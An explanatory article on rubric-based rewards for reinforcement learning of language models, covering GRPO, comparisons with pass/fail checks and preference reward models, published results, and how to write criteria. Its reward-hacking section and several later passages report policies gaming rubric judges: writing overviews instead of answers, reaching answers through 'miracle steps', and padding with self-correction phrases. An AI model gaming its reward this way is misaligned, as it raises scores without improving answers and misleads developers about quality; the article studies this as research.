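# Rubric-based rewards for training language models on open-ended tasks

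## What a rubric-based reward is

A rubric-based reward is a score for a language model's answer that training tries to increase. Someone writes a list of criteria for a good answer to a question, a second language model decides which criteria the model's answer meets, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. The method spread in 2025 among researchers who wanted to train models on tasks such as medical advice and writing, where a simple program can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

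A program can grade a sum by comparing the answer with the known result, and code by running tests on it. Neither method works when a parent asks what to do about a two-year-old who has had a fever of 39 °C since last night and is hardly drinking. Two paediatricians might write good replies with almost no sentences in common, so there is no single correct reply to compare against. Searching for key phrases doesn't help much either, because a program that looks for the word "emergency" will pass a reply that assures the parent there is no emergency. A reply can also be only partly right, for example if it gives sound advice on fluids but leaves out the signs that mean the child should see a doctor tonight.

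A doctor can nevertheless write down what a good reply to this parent would contain. An invented rubric for the question might run:

- The reply names signs of dehydration, such as few wet nappies, and tells the parent to get medical help if they appear.
- The reply advises the parent to offer small amounts of fluid often.
- The reply explains that the dose of a fever medicine depends on the child's weight.
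- The reply does not recommend aspirin, which can cause a rare and serious illness in children.

Anyone who reads a reply can answer each item with yes or no, and the doctor can give the item on dehydration more weight than the item on dosage.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "rubric" to educational measurement. It defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria, written in plain language, each of which a marker can check on its own. It also sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric rates several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric consists of statements that are either true of the answer or not. The parent's rubric above is atomic, as are most rubrics that researchers have turned into rewards.

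### How a reward trains a model

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each choice is partly random, so asking the same question sixteen times will usually produce sixteen different replies. In reinforcement learning, the trainer samples several of these replies to a prompt, gives each one a score (the reward), and adjusts the model's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The trainer then repeats this with new batches of prompts. The model being trained is called the policy. It learns from the scores of its own attempts and doesn't need to be shown a correct answer, so what it learns depends heavily on what the score measures.

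In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a loop of this kind at Scale AI, a training-data company, to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers from the model, had OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4o-mini score them, and updated the model with the Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) algorithm.

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the sampled answers to the same prompt. Answers that score above the average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. A score of 0.6 therefore makes an answer more likely when the group averages 0.4, and less likely when the group averages 0.8. This keeps an easy prompt, on which every answer does well, from outweighing a hard one. It also means that a criterion has no effect on the policy if all sixteen answers meet it or none does, because it changes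 every score in the group by the same amount.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, typically the model before this stage of training. The penalty limits how far the policy will change to get a high score, but it doesn't make the score more accurate.

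### Where the score can come from

The simplest reward is a pass/fail check that gives 1 if a program accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits it with much of the recent progress in models that reason at length, arguing that a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned scorer and so permits longer training runs. The method only works on tasks where a program can check the answer. Even in mathematics, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), being able to verify the result does not determine what to reward or by how much, since a developer may also care about style, consistency or the length of an answer.

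For open-ended tasks, developers have mostly relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate model, the preference reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answer people would favour, and its prediction, a single number, serves as the reward. This works for any subject on which people have preferences. Gunjal and colleagues object that such models need a great many comparisons and learn to rely on superficial features such as length, formatting and annotators' quirks. Wolfe adds that the standard is hard to control because it exists only implicitly, across thousands of choices. A developer who wants answers to be more cautious about drug doses has no text to edit and may have to collect new comparisons.

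A cheaper option is to have a language model, called a judge (many papers write "verifier" or "grader"), evaluate answers. A judge can compare two answers, rate one answer alone, or rate it alongside a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. A single overall rating, say from 1 to 10, given without itemised criteria is called a Likert score, after the rating scales used in questionnaires.

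Judges have known faults. Wolfe lists a preference for longer answers, a preference for the judge's own answers, sensitivity to the order in which two answers appear, and poor performance on questions the judge couldn't answer itself. Judges also tend to bunch their ratings, so that nearly everything gets a 3 on a five-point scale. This is a problem under GRPO because when the sixteen ratings are nearly all alike, the differences between them are largely noise.

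A rubric-based reward still uses a judge but asks it more specific questions. A judge asked to rate the reply to the parent from 1 to 10 has to decide by itself what matters and how much. When asked whether the reply tells the parent to get help if the child shows signs of dehydration, it only has to read the reply. Gunjal and colleagues describe rubrics as a middle ground between pass/fail checks and preference rankings, and they point out that a pass/fail check is a limiting case of a rubric, with a single criterion that a program decides. Rubrics can be used for more tasks than pass/fail checks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that they depend strongly on the quality of the judge. A program that checks a sum is almost never wrong, whereas each yes or no on a rubric depends on another model's reading of a text.

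### From constitutions to checklists

The first examples came from safety training. In 2022 Anthropic researchers published Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and compares answers using a fixed list of written principles, and its preferences are used in training instead of human ones. In 2024 OpenAI researchers published rule-based rewards. Shan and Shao credit that work with showing that short rules in ordinary language could be combined and used directly as rewards for safe behaviour. According to Wolfe, developers turned to written rules for safety because safety policies change often, and each change makes some of the existing human comparisons obsolete, whereas a written rule can be replaced quickly.

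These forerunners differ from the later rubrics chiefly in scope. A constitution applies to every prompt, while the rubric for the feverish child is useful only for that question. In probabilistic terms, Shan and Shao describe a constitution as a prior, a general expectation about which criteria matter before the question is known, and a rubric as that expectation updated for the question. They offer this as a common vocabulary and warn that it doesn't mean the systems carry out exact probabilistic inference. The comparison is still useful because it suggests that per-prompt rubrics provide criteria that fit the case but require a new list for every prompt.

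The best-known collection of such lists, HealthBench, was originally written for evaluation. OpenAI released it in May 2025 to test how models handle conversations about health. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, a little under ten for each. Each criterion applies to a particular conversation and has a weight that adds or subtracts points. A language model decides whether an answer meets each one. A criterion has to meet a higher standard when it is used for training than when it is used to rank finished models, because the reward must remain reliable while thousands of updates push the model towards whatever the criterion happens to measure.

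Within two months, researchers had used such criteria for training. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Because physicians are expensive, the team's main experiments used rubrics that language models wrote from reference answers, covering some 20,000 medical prompts and about as many in science. They reported in July 2025 that policies trained this way scored higher on HealthBench than policies trained on plain Likert scores. The same year, Viswanathan and colleagues extracted checklists from users' instructions. They used the checklist scores to pair better answers with worse ones and trained the policy on those pairs, so a rubric can guide training without GRPO. Huang and colleagues built a large repository of reusable rubrics for their Rubric Anchors work.

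### What AI laboratories have reported

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, described a similar method, the "Self-Critique Rubric Reward", in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), published in the same month as the work at Scale AI. For prompts with no checkable answer, the model writes several replies and then ranks them itself, comparing them in pairs against a combination of rubrics. Some rubrics state the general values that Moonshot wants in an assistant, some are meant to block tricks that raise the reward, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. The model may weigh the rubrics against its own sense of quality, though Moonshot can mark some of them as mandatory. So K2's reward is looser than a checklist, where the items met determine the score.

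Kimi's post announcing the model gives a research report as the typical example of a task that no one can verify automatically. It also mentions using rubrics to filter training data. When simulated agents practise using software tools, a judge checks the results against a rubric for each task and keeps only the good examples.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, went further. In its account of its fourth generation of models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it says it has dropped conventional preference reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, it assembles training data with rubrics, and the policy itself does the judging. DeepSeek trains the model's judging and answering together using GRPO, and claims that this makes scoring very robust with only a small amount of human annotation. The passage making this claim gives no measurements to support it.

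Zhipu AI's report on its own model, *GLM-5* (2026), is less explicit about rubrics. For general tasks, Zhipu combines fixed rules, learned reward models and language models that produce "scalar or structured evaluations", which could include rubrics. It combines them because it considers learned reward models steady but easier for the policy to exploit, and language-model judges harder to exploit but noisier.

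Both Moonshot and DeepSeek let the policy grade its own outputs, which most published experiments with rubrics avoid. This needs no separate judge model, and the judge improves as the policy does. But Wolfe's point about questions that a judge can't answer itself applies here too. A model that hasn't learned that aspirin is dangerous for small children won't mark down an answer for omitting the warning unless the rubric mentions it. Moonshot tries to address this by continuing to retrain the judge on prompts whose answers a program can check, in the hope that better judgement there carries over to other prompts. Whether it does is an empirical question that the company's own description can't settle.

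These are companies' accounts of their own methods, and they omit a lot, including how much of the training used rubrics. Shan and Shao consider industrial practice only partially documented. OpenAI's research on rule-based rewards and HealthBench is public, but publishing a method doesn't establish that a company trains its current products that way.

### Reward hacking

Every reward described here is a proxy. The parent wants good advice, but training can only raise a score that is supposed to track good advice. Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising that score while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a risk whenever reinforcement learning optimises an imperfect proxy. It can happen without any intent on the policy's part, because if a flawed answer scores above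 its group's average, GRPO makes answers like it more common.

Wolfe expects rubrics to help because detailed criteria make a judge more reliable and so harder to exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, agree that rubrics are easier to interpret and control than a single overall rating, but stress that they are still proxies. They describe two ways the reward can go wrong. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, for example by counting vague advice to "keep an eye on things" as naming the signs of dehydration. Or the judge may apply every criterion correctly, but the rubric may leave something out. The four items about the feverish child don't penalise a reply that runs to three pages and leaves the urgent advice until the end, or one that meets all four and adds a false claim about antibiotics.

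A better judge can reduce the vague-answer problem, but it can't correct for a fault that the rubric never mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues add that the danger can grow during training, since a policy that adapts to a fixed rubric may find it easier to exploit. A pass/fail check on a sum is narrow, but it is hard to satisfy with a wrong answer. A rubric covers far more of what the parent cares about, but every added criterion gives the policy one more thing it can learn to appear to satisfy. It remains open whether rubrics capture what people want better than pass/fail checks do, or mainly give the policy new ways to raise its score without answering better.

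## Choosing between a rubric and a pass/fail check

A developer can choose among five rewards: a pass/fail check, a plain Likert score, a Likert score from a judge that also sees a reference answer, a preference reward model, or a rubric. They differ in what the developer must supply before training and in which faults they fail to penalize.

A pass/fail check needs a known result or a set of tests. If those exist, checking every answer takes very little compute. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the signal is sparse, because the policy gets a single verdict on a whole solution and no information about which step made it right or wrong. A correct answer reached by a lucky guess gets the same reward as one backed by a proof.

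A plain Likert score needs only a judge, but without a stated standard the judge can miss obvious faults. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. The judge gave 100 out of 100 both to a correct translation and to an answer that began in Spanish and then broke down into fragments of several languages.

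Showing the judge a reference answer gives it a fixed standard, but the developer then needs a good answer for every prompt, and a reply that is good in a different way from the reference may lose marks.

Developers need human comparisons to train a preference reward model, unless they use an existing one. The model's hidden standard can also produce odd scores. When the prompt asked for a sentence containing the word "dense", the Skywork reward model, a leading open model, gave two equally correct sentences scores of 33.1 and 8.0.

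A rubric takes more preparation than a pass/fail check, and checking its items one by one requires a separate judgement for each. Anything the rubric omits has no effect on the score.

A formula makes precise the earlier point that a pass/fail check is a rubric with one criterion. Gunjal and colleagues write the reward for an answer as

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose the doctor weights the four items about the feverish child 5 for dehydration, 3 for fluids, 2 for dosage and 5 for aspirin. A reply that meets everything except the dosage item scores 13/15, or about 0.87. Now cut the list to one criterion with a weight of 1, and let a program decide it by comparing the answer with the known result. The formula then gives 1 or 0, which is the pass/fail check.

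So a rubric can express any reward that a pass/fail check can, and a developer can start from a check and add criteria to it. But the formula doesn't account for the judge's reliability. If a judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it grades every item on a ten-item rubric correctly for only about 60% of answers.

### The argument that rubrics capture intent better

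The argument rests on four claims:

1. The quality of an answer has several parts.
2. Someone can write those parts down.
3. A judge can check each part.
4. The weighted sum of the verdicts tracks the quality of the whole answer.

It is easy to accept that the quality of medical advice has separate parts. The same holds even in mathematics, where a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning (discussed below). The evidence against this view comes from JudgmentBench, a set of expert legal tasks described by Chen and colleagues. Rubric scores recovered the true ranking of answers with a rank correlation of only 0.150, while comparing answers in pairs reached 0.908 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that quality in some expert work can't be split into items and checked separately. A lawyer may be able to tell which of two briefs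 is better without being able to write a list of criteria that would have picked it out.

The evidence is mixed on whether people can write down the parts of a good answer. In ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for long research reports, 39.4% of the criteria cover things that users expect but never state. Experts can evidently spell out much of what people leave unsaid, but the work took them more than 2,800 hours. Language models write most training rubrics, and Chen and colleagues report two studies that found problems with these. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy by 27% on average, because the models had concentrated on format and length. Shen and colleagues found that naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on a test of judging from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%.

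Gupta and colleagues proved that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true reward function that the criteria fail to predict at all. Chen and colleagues use this theorem to argue both that single-number rewards must fail and that rubrics are limited. It doesn't support the first claim, because it is about fixed lists of criteria and so gives no reason to prefer a fixed rubric to a reward model. It does give a reason to write a new list for each prompt. Its practical force is also limited, since the reward function that the criteria miss need not resemble anything a person wants.

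The best evidence that judges can check the parts of an answer comes from Gunjal and colleagues. They took about 3,000 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved and had a language model write a worse version of each, for example by dropping a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. Judges of several sizes then scored both versions from 1 to 10. The rubric made judges of every size more likely to score the approved answer higher, and it helped the smallest judges most. But the worse answers had missing or altered content, which a checklist catches easily. A policy under training may instead produce answers that only appear to contain the right content. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that rubrics make judges more accurate on ordinary samples and less accurate on adversarial ones. They also cite Pombal and colleagues, who found that judges credited wrong answers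 from their own model family up to half the time, even when the criteria were fully objective.

The claim about the weighted sum is the weakest of the four. A plain sum ignores dependence between criteria, so it gives credit for a careful explanation of the dose even when the reply recommends the wrong medicine and the explanation is useless. The sum can also include criteria that don't matter. A separate team, also led by an author named Chen, compared rubric items with business conversion rates and found that some tracked the outcome well while others had almost no relation to it, so adding them all up diluted the useful ones. Yes/no criteria also separate poor answers from acceptable ones better than good answers from excellent ones, so the sum becomes less informative as training pushes the policy towards the top of the scale.

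The main evidence for the claim is that policies trained on rubrics score better than policies trained on the alternatives, but this evidence needs a closer look.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained their policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their model-written rubrics averaged about 7.5 items per question, with each item marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

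One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has one essential item for applying the formula and another for recommending the smaller dose, so an answer that calculates 780 and recommends all of it earns credit only for the first. A pass/fail check on the dose would give that answer no credit. Neither reward is obviously right, since the arithmetic is sound but the advice could harm the patient.

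The baselines used the same policy and judge. In one, GPT-4o-mini gave each answer a plain rating from 1 to 10, and in another it rated the answer against a reference answer. The rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher than the plain-rating policy on HealthBench and about 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points. A third baseline used the same four generic criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and correct, and did worse than the question-specific rubrics.

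The most informative comparison came from the experiment that both trained and tested on HealthBench prompts. The scores below are shares of the available HealthBench points:

| | No reference answer | Reference answer available |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives a plain rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Replacing the plain rating with the best rubric adds 12 points, but a reference answer without any rubric already adds 7.8. A developer who already has good reference answers therefore gains 4.2 more points from the rubric. A rubric whose author never saw a reference does about as well as a reference with no rubric. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric variant significantly beats the reference-based rating, but the gap is 0.3 points and they give no margin of error. Rubrics written by physicians gave 34.8%, close to the result for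 model-written ones.

The best-scoring variant had the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall rating, instead of adding up separate verdicts. The headline figures are therefore stronger evidence for showing the criteria to a judge than for using the weighted sum above.

GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in the evaluation, so it is unclear how much of the HealthBench gain a doctor or a stronger judge would recognise. The policies trained on Likert scores could also learn GPT-4o-mini's preferences, so the shared judge doesn't by itself explain why the rubric-trained policies did better. But HealthBench is scored with rubrics, so policies trained to meet itemised criteria as GPT-4o-mini interprets them had practised something close to the test. Later work has shown that GPT-4o-mini can be gamed. GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids this problem because its answers are multiple-choice letters, but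 the policy tested on it was trained on science prompts, so its gain isn't evidence that the medical advice improved.

The advantage of rubrics over plain ratings also varied with the training judge. In a further set of runs, it was 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

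### Checklists compared with reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues compared rubrics with the preference reward models that most developers would otherwise use. Their method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), starts with 130,000 instructions that real users gave to chatbots. For each instruction, four models of different sizes wrote answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then listed the ways an answer could fail, turned them into yes/no questions and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100.

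The same large model, acting as judge, scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100, and the team averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. When a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a given word, they averaged its result with the judge's score. They then used a weighted average over the items to decide which of two answers was better, and trained the policy on those pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

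For a fair comparison, the baselines were copies of the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained in the same way but with a different method for picking the better answer. These methods included two ready-made reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

| Who picks the better answer | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
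|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (policy before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with a checklist (RLCF) | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three tests measure how well a model satisfies an instruction's explicit constraints, and the last two measure how often its answers beat another model's in general conversation. Only the checklist policy improved on all five. The comparison with the bare judge is the cleanest because both use the same judge model, and the checklist scores higher in every column.

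"Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models" overstates its results in its title. Checklists look better for instructions with several stated requirements, but a good reward model looks at least as good for ordinary conversation. The Skywork reward model is clearly ahead of the paper's checklist method, RLCF, on AlpacaEval and slightly ahead on Arena-Hard. RLCF's gain on IFEval is small, and Viswanathan and colleagues attribute slight differences on that test to noise. Checklists were also less useful for a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. Starting from the base Qwen2.5-7B, training on example conversations scored 55.8 on FollowBench, and RLCF scored 51.7.

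One result doesn't fit the four-part argument neatly. Checklist scores did worse than the reward models on RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer can pick the better of two answers. On its safety questions they got 71.4, against 93.0 for Skywork. Yet training on checklist scores produced the better policy on most of the tests above. Viswanathan and colleagues note that other researchers have also found a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and its usefulness in training. A rubric score can therefore be a useful reward without tracking overall quality very closely, but that also makes a rise in the score weak evidence that overall quality has risen.

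There was an early sign of this in the team's own runs. Some policies learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer, which apparently satisfied the checklists. The team had thought it too obvious to write down that an answer should address the request directly, without irrelevant material and in a suitable tone. They then added this to every checklist as a criterion with the maximum weight.

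The method also takes a lot of compute. Grading all the answers took about four days on eight high-end GPUs. Using five scores for each item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half, but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

### Adding a rubric to a pass/fail check

RLCF mixes both kinds of reward in one checklist, and the mixture scored 75.3 on FollowBench, compared with 73.6 for the programs alone and 73.8 for the judge alone. A developer can also keep a pass/fail check on the final result and use a rubric for what the check misses. Mathematics is the natural place to try this because the check is very reliable there.

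*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how often a policy trained only on final answers reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Four annotators read solutions from a small Qwen model and sorted the faulty ones into six kinds. In one kind, the reasoning is wrong but the numbers happen to work out, as when someone reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In another, called a miracle step, the reasoning breaks down and the solution then states the correct value with no derivation.

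When the researchers made the model answer without working through the problem first, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of faulty solution. They suspect that the model had memorised many of the answers, but say the link is only a correlation. Stronger models also gave unsound solutions. On 32 questions chosen because the small model had only ever solved them by bad reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 solutions and 12 of o4-mini's 25 were unsound.

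A pass/fail reward reinforces these faults. To penalise them, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem, with criteria aimed at the faults the annotators had found, and score sample solutions from 0 to 10. They then trained a small model to reproduce those scores and used it as the training judge. They tested whether each policy could produce at least one correct and soundly argued solution in 1,024 attempts at a problem. On a 2024 American competition paper, the pass/fail policy did so on 26.7% of problems and the rubric policy on 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but slips that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer and more complete solutions.

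Gemini also graded that test, but this time the team compared its verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement and no bias towards the rubric-trained policy. The HealthBench comparison had no such check. One limitation the team lists is that it can't say how much of the gain comes from the rubrics and how much from Gemini's ability as a teacher. Another problem is that 17.6% of the solutions the judge scored 10 out of 10 had faulty reasoning.

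A single reward for a whole solution, whether it comes from a pass/fail check or a rubric, reinforces wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer and discourages right steps in solutions that don't. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge mark every step in 1,000 solutions from a Qwen model. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% were right.

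Their remedy is to have the judge attach each criterion to the step it concerns. The policy's update then combines the usual pass/fail comparison with the group and a smaller adjustment for each step, based on how that step compares with the same step in the other solutions. Because the two are normalised separately, noise in the rubric verdicts can't shift the pass/fail baseline. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 72.5 this way, against 69.0 with one rubric score per solution and 67.3 with pass/fail alone. The 32-billion-parameter policy scored 75.8, 73.1 and 72.3 respectively.

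A conventional rubric added 1.7 points at the smaller size and 0.8 at the larger. Keeping the pass/fail reward but switching from GRPO to DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, added 8.7 points at the smaller size. For a mathematics task, it makes sense to get the training recipe right before commissioning thousands of rubrics.

Rubric rewards also changed how the policy wrote. With one rubric score per solution, self-correction phrases rose from 0.9 to 25.4 per answer, and 48.1% of the answers on one competition paper went round in loops. Xie and colleagues call this reward hacking, since visible rechecking can earn credit without improving the result. The looping may not be due to the reward, however, because the untrained model looped even more often by the same measure, at 56.8%. Their step-wise version reduced looping to 26.5%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that rewards for intermediate steps,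 though denser than rewards for results, are easier to hack when badly specified.

Other designs limit the damage by making rubric credit depend on the result. In LongTraceRL (Chen et al.), only correct answers can earn rubric credit, so a policy can't make up for a wrong answer with good working. StitchCUDA, which trains models to write code, combines rubric scores with the outcome of running the program, so code that looks right but doesn't work gains nothing.

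### Which reward suits which task

A pass/fail check is the better choice when a program can decide whether the answer is correct and the developer cares mainly about the result. It is still a sensible starting point when other things matter a little, since Xie and colleagues' figures suggest that a rubric improves final accuracy only modestly.

When it matters how the model reaches an answer, such as when students will read the solutions or engineers will maintain the code, the evidence favours keeping the pass/fail check and adding a rubric. The same applies when the model seems to be recalling answers. Giving rubric credit only when the result is correct looks safest, and on long problems, attaching criteria to individual steps is worth the extra work.

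When an open-ended task has no pass/fail check, a rubric is most justified if the requirements are separate and a judge can verify each one from the text. Examples include instructions with several explicit constraints and medical questions where a good answer has to include certain facts. The developer also needs someone competent to write the criteria. Otherwise, a Likert score against a reference answer is the more cautious option, because it produced about two-thirds of the HealthBench gain and a bad rubric can be worse than none.

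Preference reward models still suit general conversation and matters of taste, particularly when a developer already has the comparisons or can borrow a good model. They also suit work like the legal tasks above, where experts can rank answers much more reliably than they can list the criteria for a good one. On safety, the RewardBench scores are a reason not to rely on checklists extracted from the user's instruction, which may omit harm the answer could do.

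A plain Likert score was not the best method in any of these comparisons. It is useful mainly as a baseline, because it takes little work to set up and a rubric that can't beat it isn't worth writing.

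## Writing the criteria

A developer using a rubric has to choose who writes it, how many items to include, whether every prompt needs its own list, how to weight the items and which errors should lose marks. Gunjal and colleagues tested most of these choices one at a time, training a policy on each kind of rubric and scoring it on held-out HealthBench prompts. The policy trained on rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote from reference answers scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another, although the set-up appears to be the same, so a difference of a point or so is too small to act on.

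### Who writes the rubric

Because a training run needs thousands of rubrics, language models write most of them. Gunjal and colleagues told their model to write 7 to 20 items per question. Each item has a short title, a weight and one sentence that states exactly what to look for, in terms that a reader with no medical training could check. Their example item about kidney stones names the best scan, a helical CT without contrast. If it said only "names the best scan for kidney stones", the judge would have to know which scan that is.

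Items written this way supply the medical knowledge in the rubric, so the judge needs less of its own. That suits an inexpensive training judge, but the writer has to get the facts right, and the easiest place to find them is a reference answer. The table shows HealthBench scores for policies trained on rubrics from different writers.

| Who wrote the rubrics | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| o3-mini, with reference answers | 35.9% |
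| Physicians | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o, without | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, without | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B, without | 32.7% |
| o3-mini, without | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B, without | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B, without | 31.1% |

In the main comparison, rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0%. Giving the same writer a reference answer therefore adds 3.5 to 4 points, more than the gap between the best and worst of the six models that wrote without one. Gunjal and colleagues' explanation is that purely synthetic rubrics miss subtle criteria, and that expert knowledge has to come from annotators or good reference answers. They also say that more capable models write better rubrics, but the table supports this only loosely. GPT-4o did best, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 32-billion one.

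Training with the physicians' rubrics worked no better than training with o3-mini's, even though physicians also wrote the criteria that HealthBench uses for scoring. This could mean that a model with a good reference answer writes rubrics as useful as a physician's, or that the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, was too crude to make use of whatever the physicians added.

*RubricRAG* (2026), which looks up rubrics for similar questions to help a model write a new one, found that machine-written rubrics differ in content from human-written ones. *AdaRubric* (2026) had five domain experts rate rubrics for 60 tasks in which a model operates websites and other software. On a scale of 1 to 5, expert-written rubrics averaged 4.5 for completeness and generated ones 4.1. The generated rubrics mostly lacked items for unusual cases, such as what to do when a website presents a CAPTCHA or limits the number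 of requests. People tend to learn about such cases by doing the task, and a reference answer won't mention them if nothing went wrong.

### How specific, and how long

A generic rubric, with the same items for every prompt, saves nearly all of the writing. But in the *AdaRubric* study, the experts gave generic rubrics only 1.6 for completeness. The four generic criteria that Gunjal and colleagues tried as a baseline also did worse than question-specific ones. *RubricRAG* compared human-written rubrics at several levels of detail and found that those written for the particular question were best at picking out the good answer from a pair. Generic items are still useful for requirements that apply to everything and that writers forget to state, such as the instruction to address the request directly, which Viswanathan and colleagues had to add to every checklist.

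Rubrics have no agreed length. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics average about 7.5 items, close to the minimum they asked for. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, uses prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria. Of its 402 prompts, 321 were for training a small Qwen model and 81 for testing it. The model's mean rubric score on the test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This small gain is probably an overestimate, because the team used the same prompts to choose which of ten saved versions to report. Some newer rubrics have more than 30 items.

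More items help up to a point. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained on only the essential items scored 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for one trained on the full rubrics. They take this as a sign that a policy learns more from a broader range of criteria. The result also fits how GRPO works, since essential items give no signal on a prompt where every sampled answer satisfies them.

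A long rubric takes more judging, and each item counts for less. With 30 equally weighted items, a reply advising a parent loses about 3% of its score if it leaves out the signs of dehydration, and it can make up the loss with one sentence on a minor item, such as keeping the room cool. Weighting items by importance is supposed to prevent this.

### Weights and penalties

Gunjal and colleagues label each item essential, important, optional or pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 when they compute the reward as a sum. When they removed the labels and gave the judge a plain list, the score was 38.8%, the highest in that comparison, against 37.2% with labels. They describe the difference as minimal, but the labels at least didn't help on this test. One possible reason is that a judge reading the whole list can often tell without labels that a dangerous dose matters more than a tidy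 layout.

Pitfalls are rubric items about errors to avoid. Removing them left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that good pitfalls are hard to generate because the writer has to anticipate the policy's mistakes, which often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. A generated pitfall may describe a mistake the policy never makes, in which case it has no effect on training.

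Two details in their appendix point to further causes. Pitfalls make up only 13% of the medical items, about one per question, and they are worded inconsistently. In the sodium bicarbonate rubric described earlier, the pitfall is that the reply "does not mention the risks" of correcting the acidity too fast, so a reply that meets the item has made the mistake. In a chemistry rubric, the pitfall is that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, so a reply that meets the item has avoided the mistake. Both items have a generated weight of −1, but are given +0.9 when the scores are summed, on the stated assumption that every pitfall describes the good behaviour. Under that scheme, a judge that applied the medical item literally would give credit for leaving out the warning. Gunjal and colleagues' best variant, in which the judge gives one overall rating, is less exposed to this because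 the judge can infer the intended meaning.

Later work also found little benefit in penalties. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one policy only on items that add points and another on a mixture that included pitfalls. The first scored 66.2 on HealthBench and the second 63.2. The researchers attribute the difference to the judge being less accurate on negative criteria, so that penalties mostly add noise to the reward.

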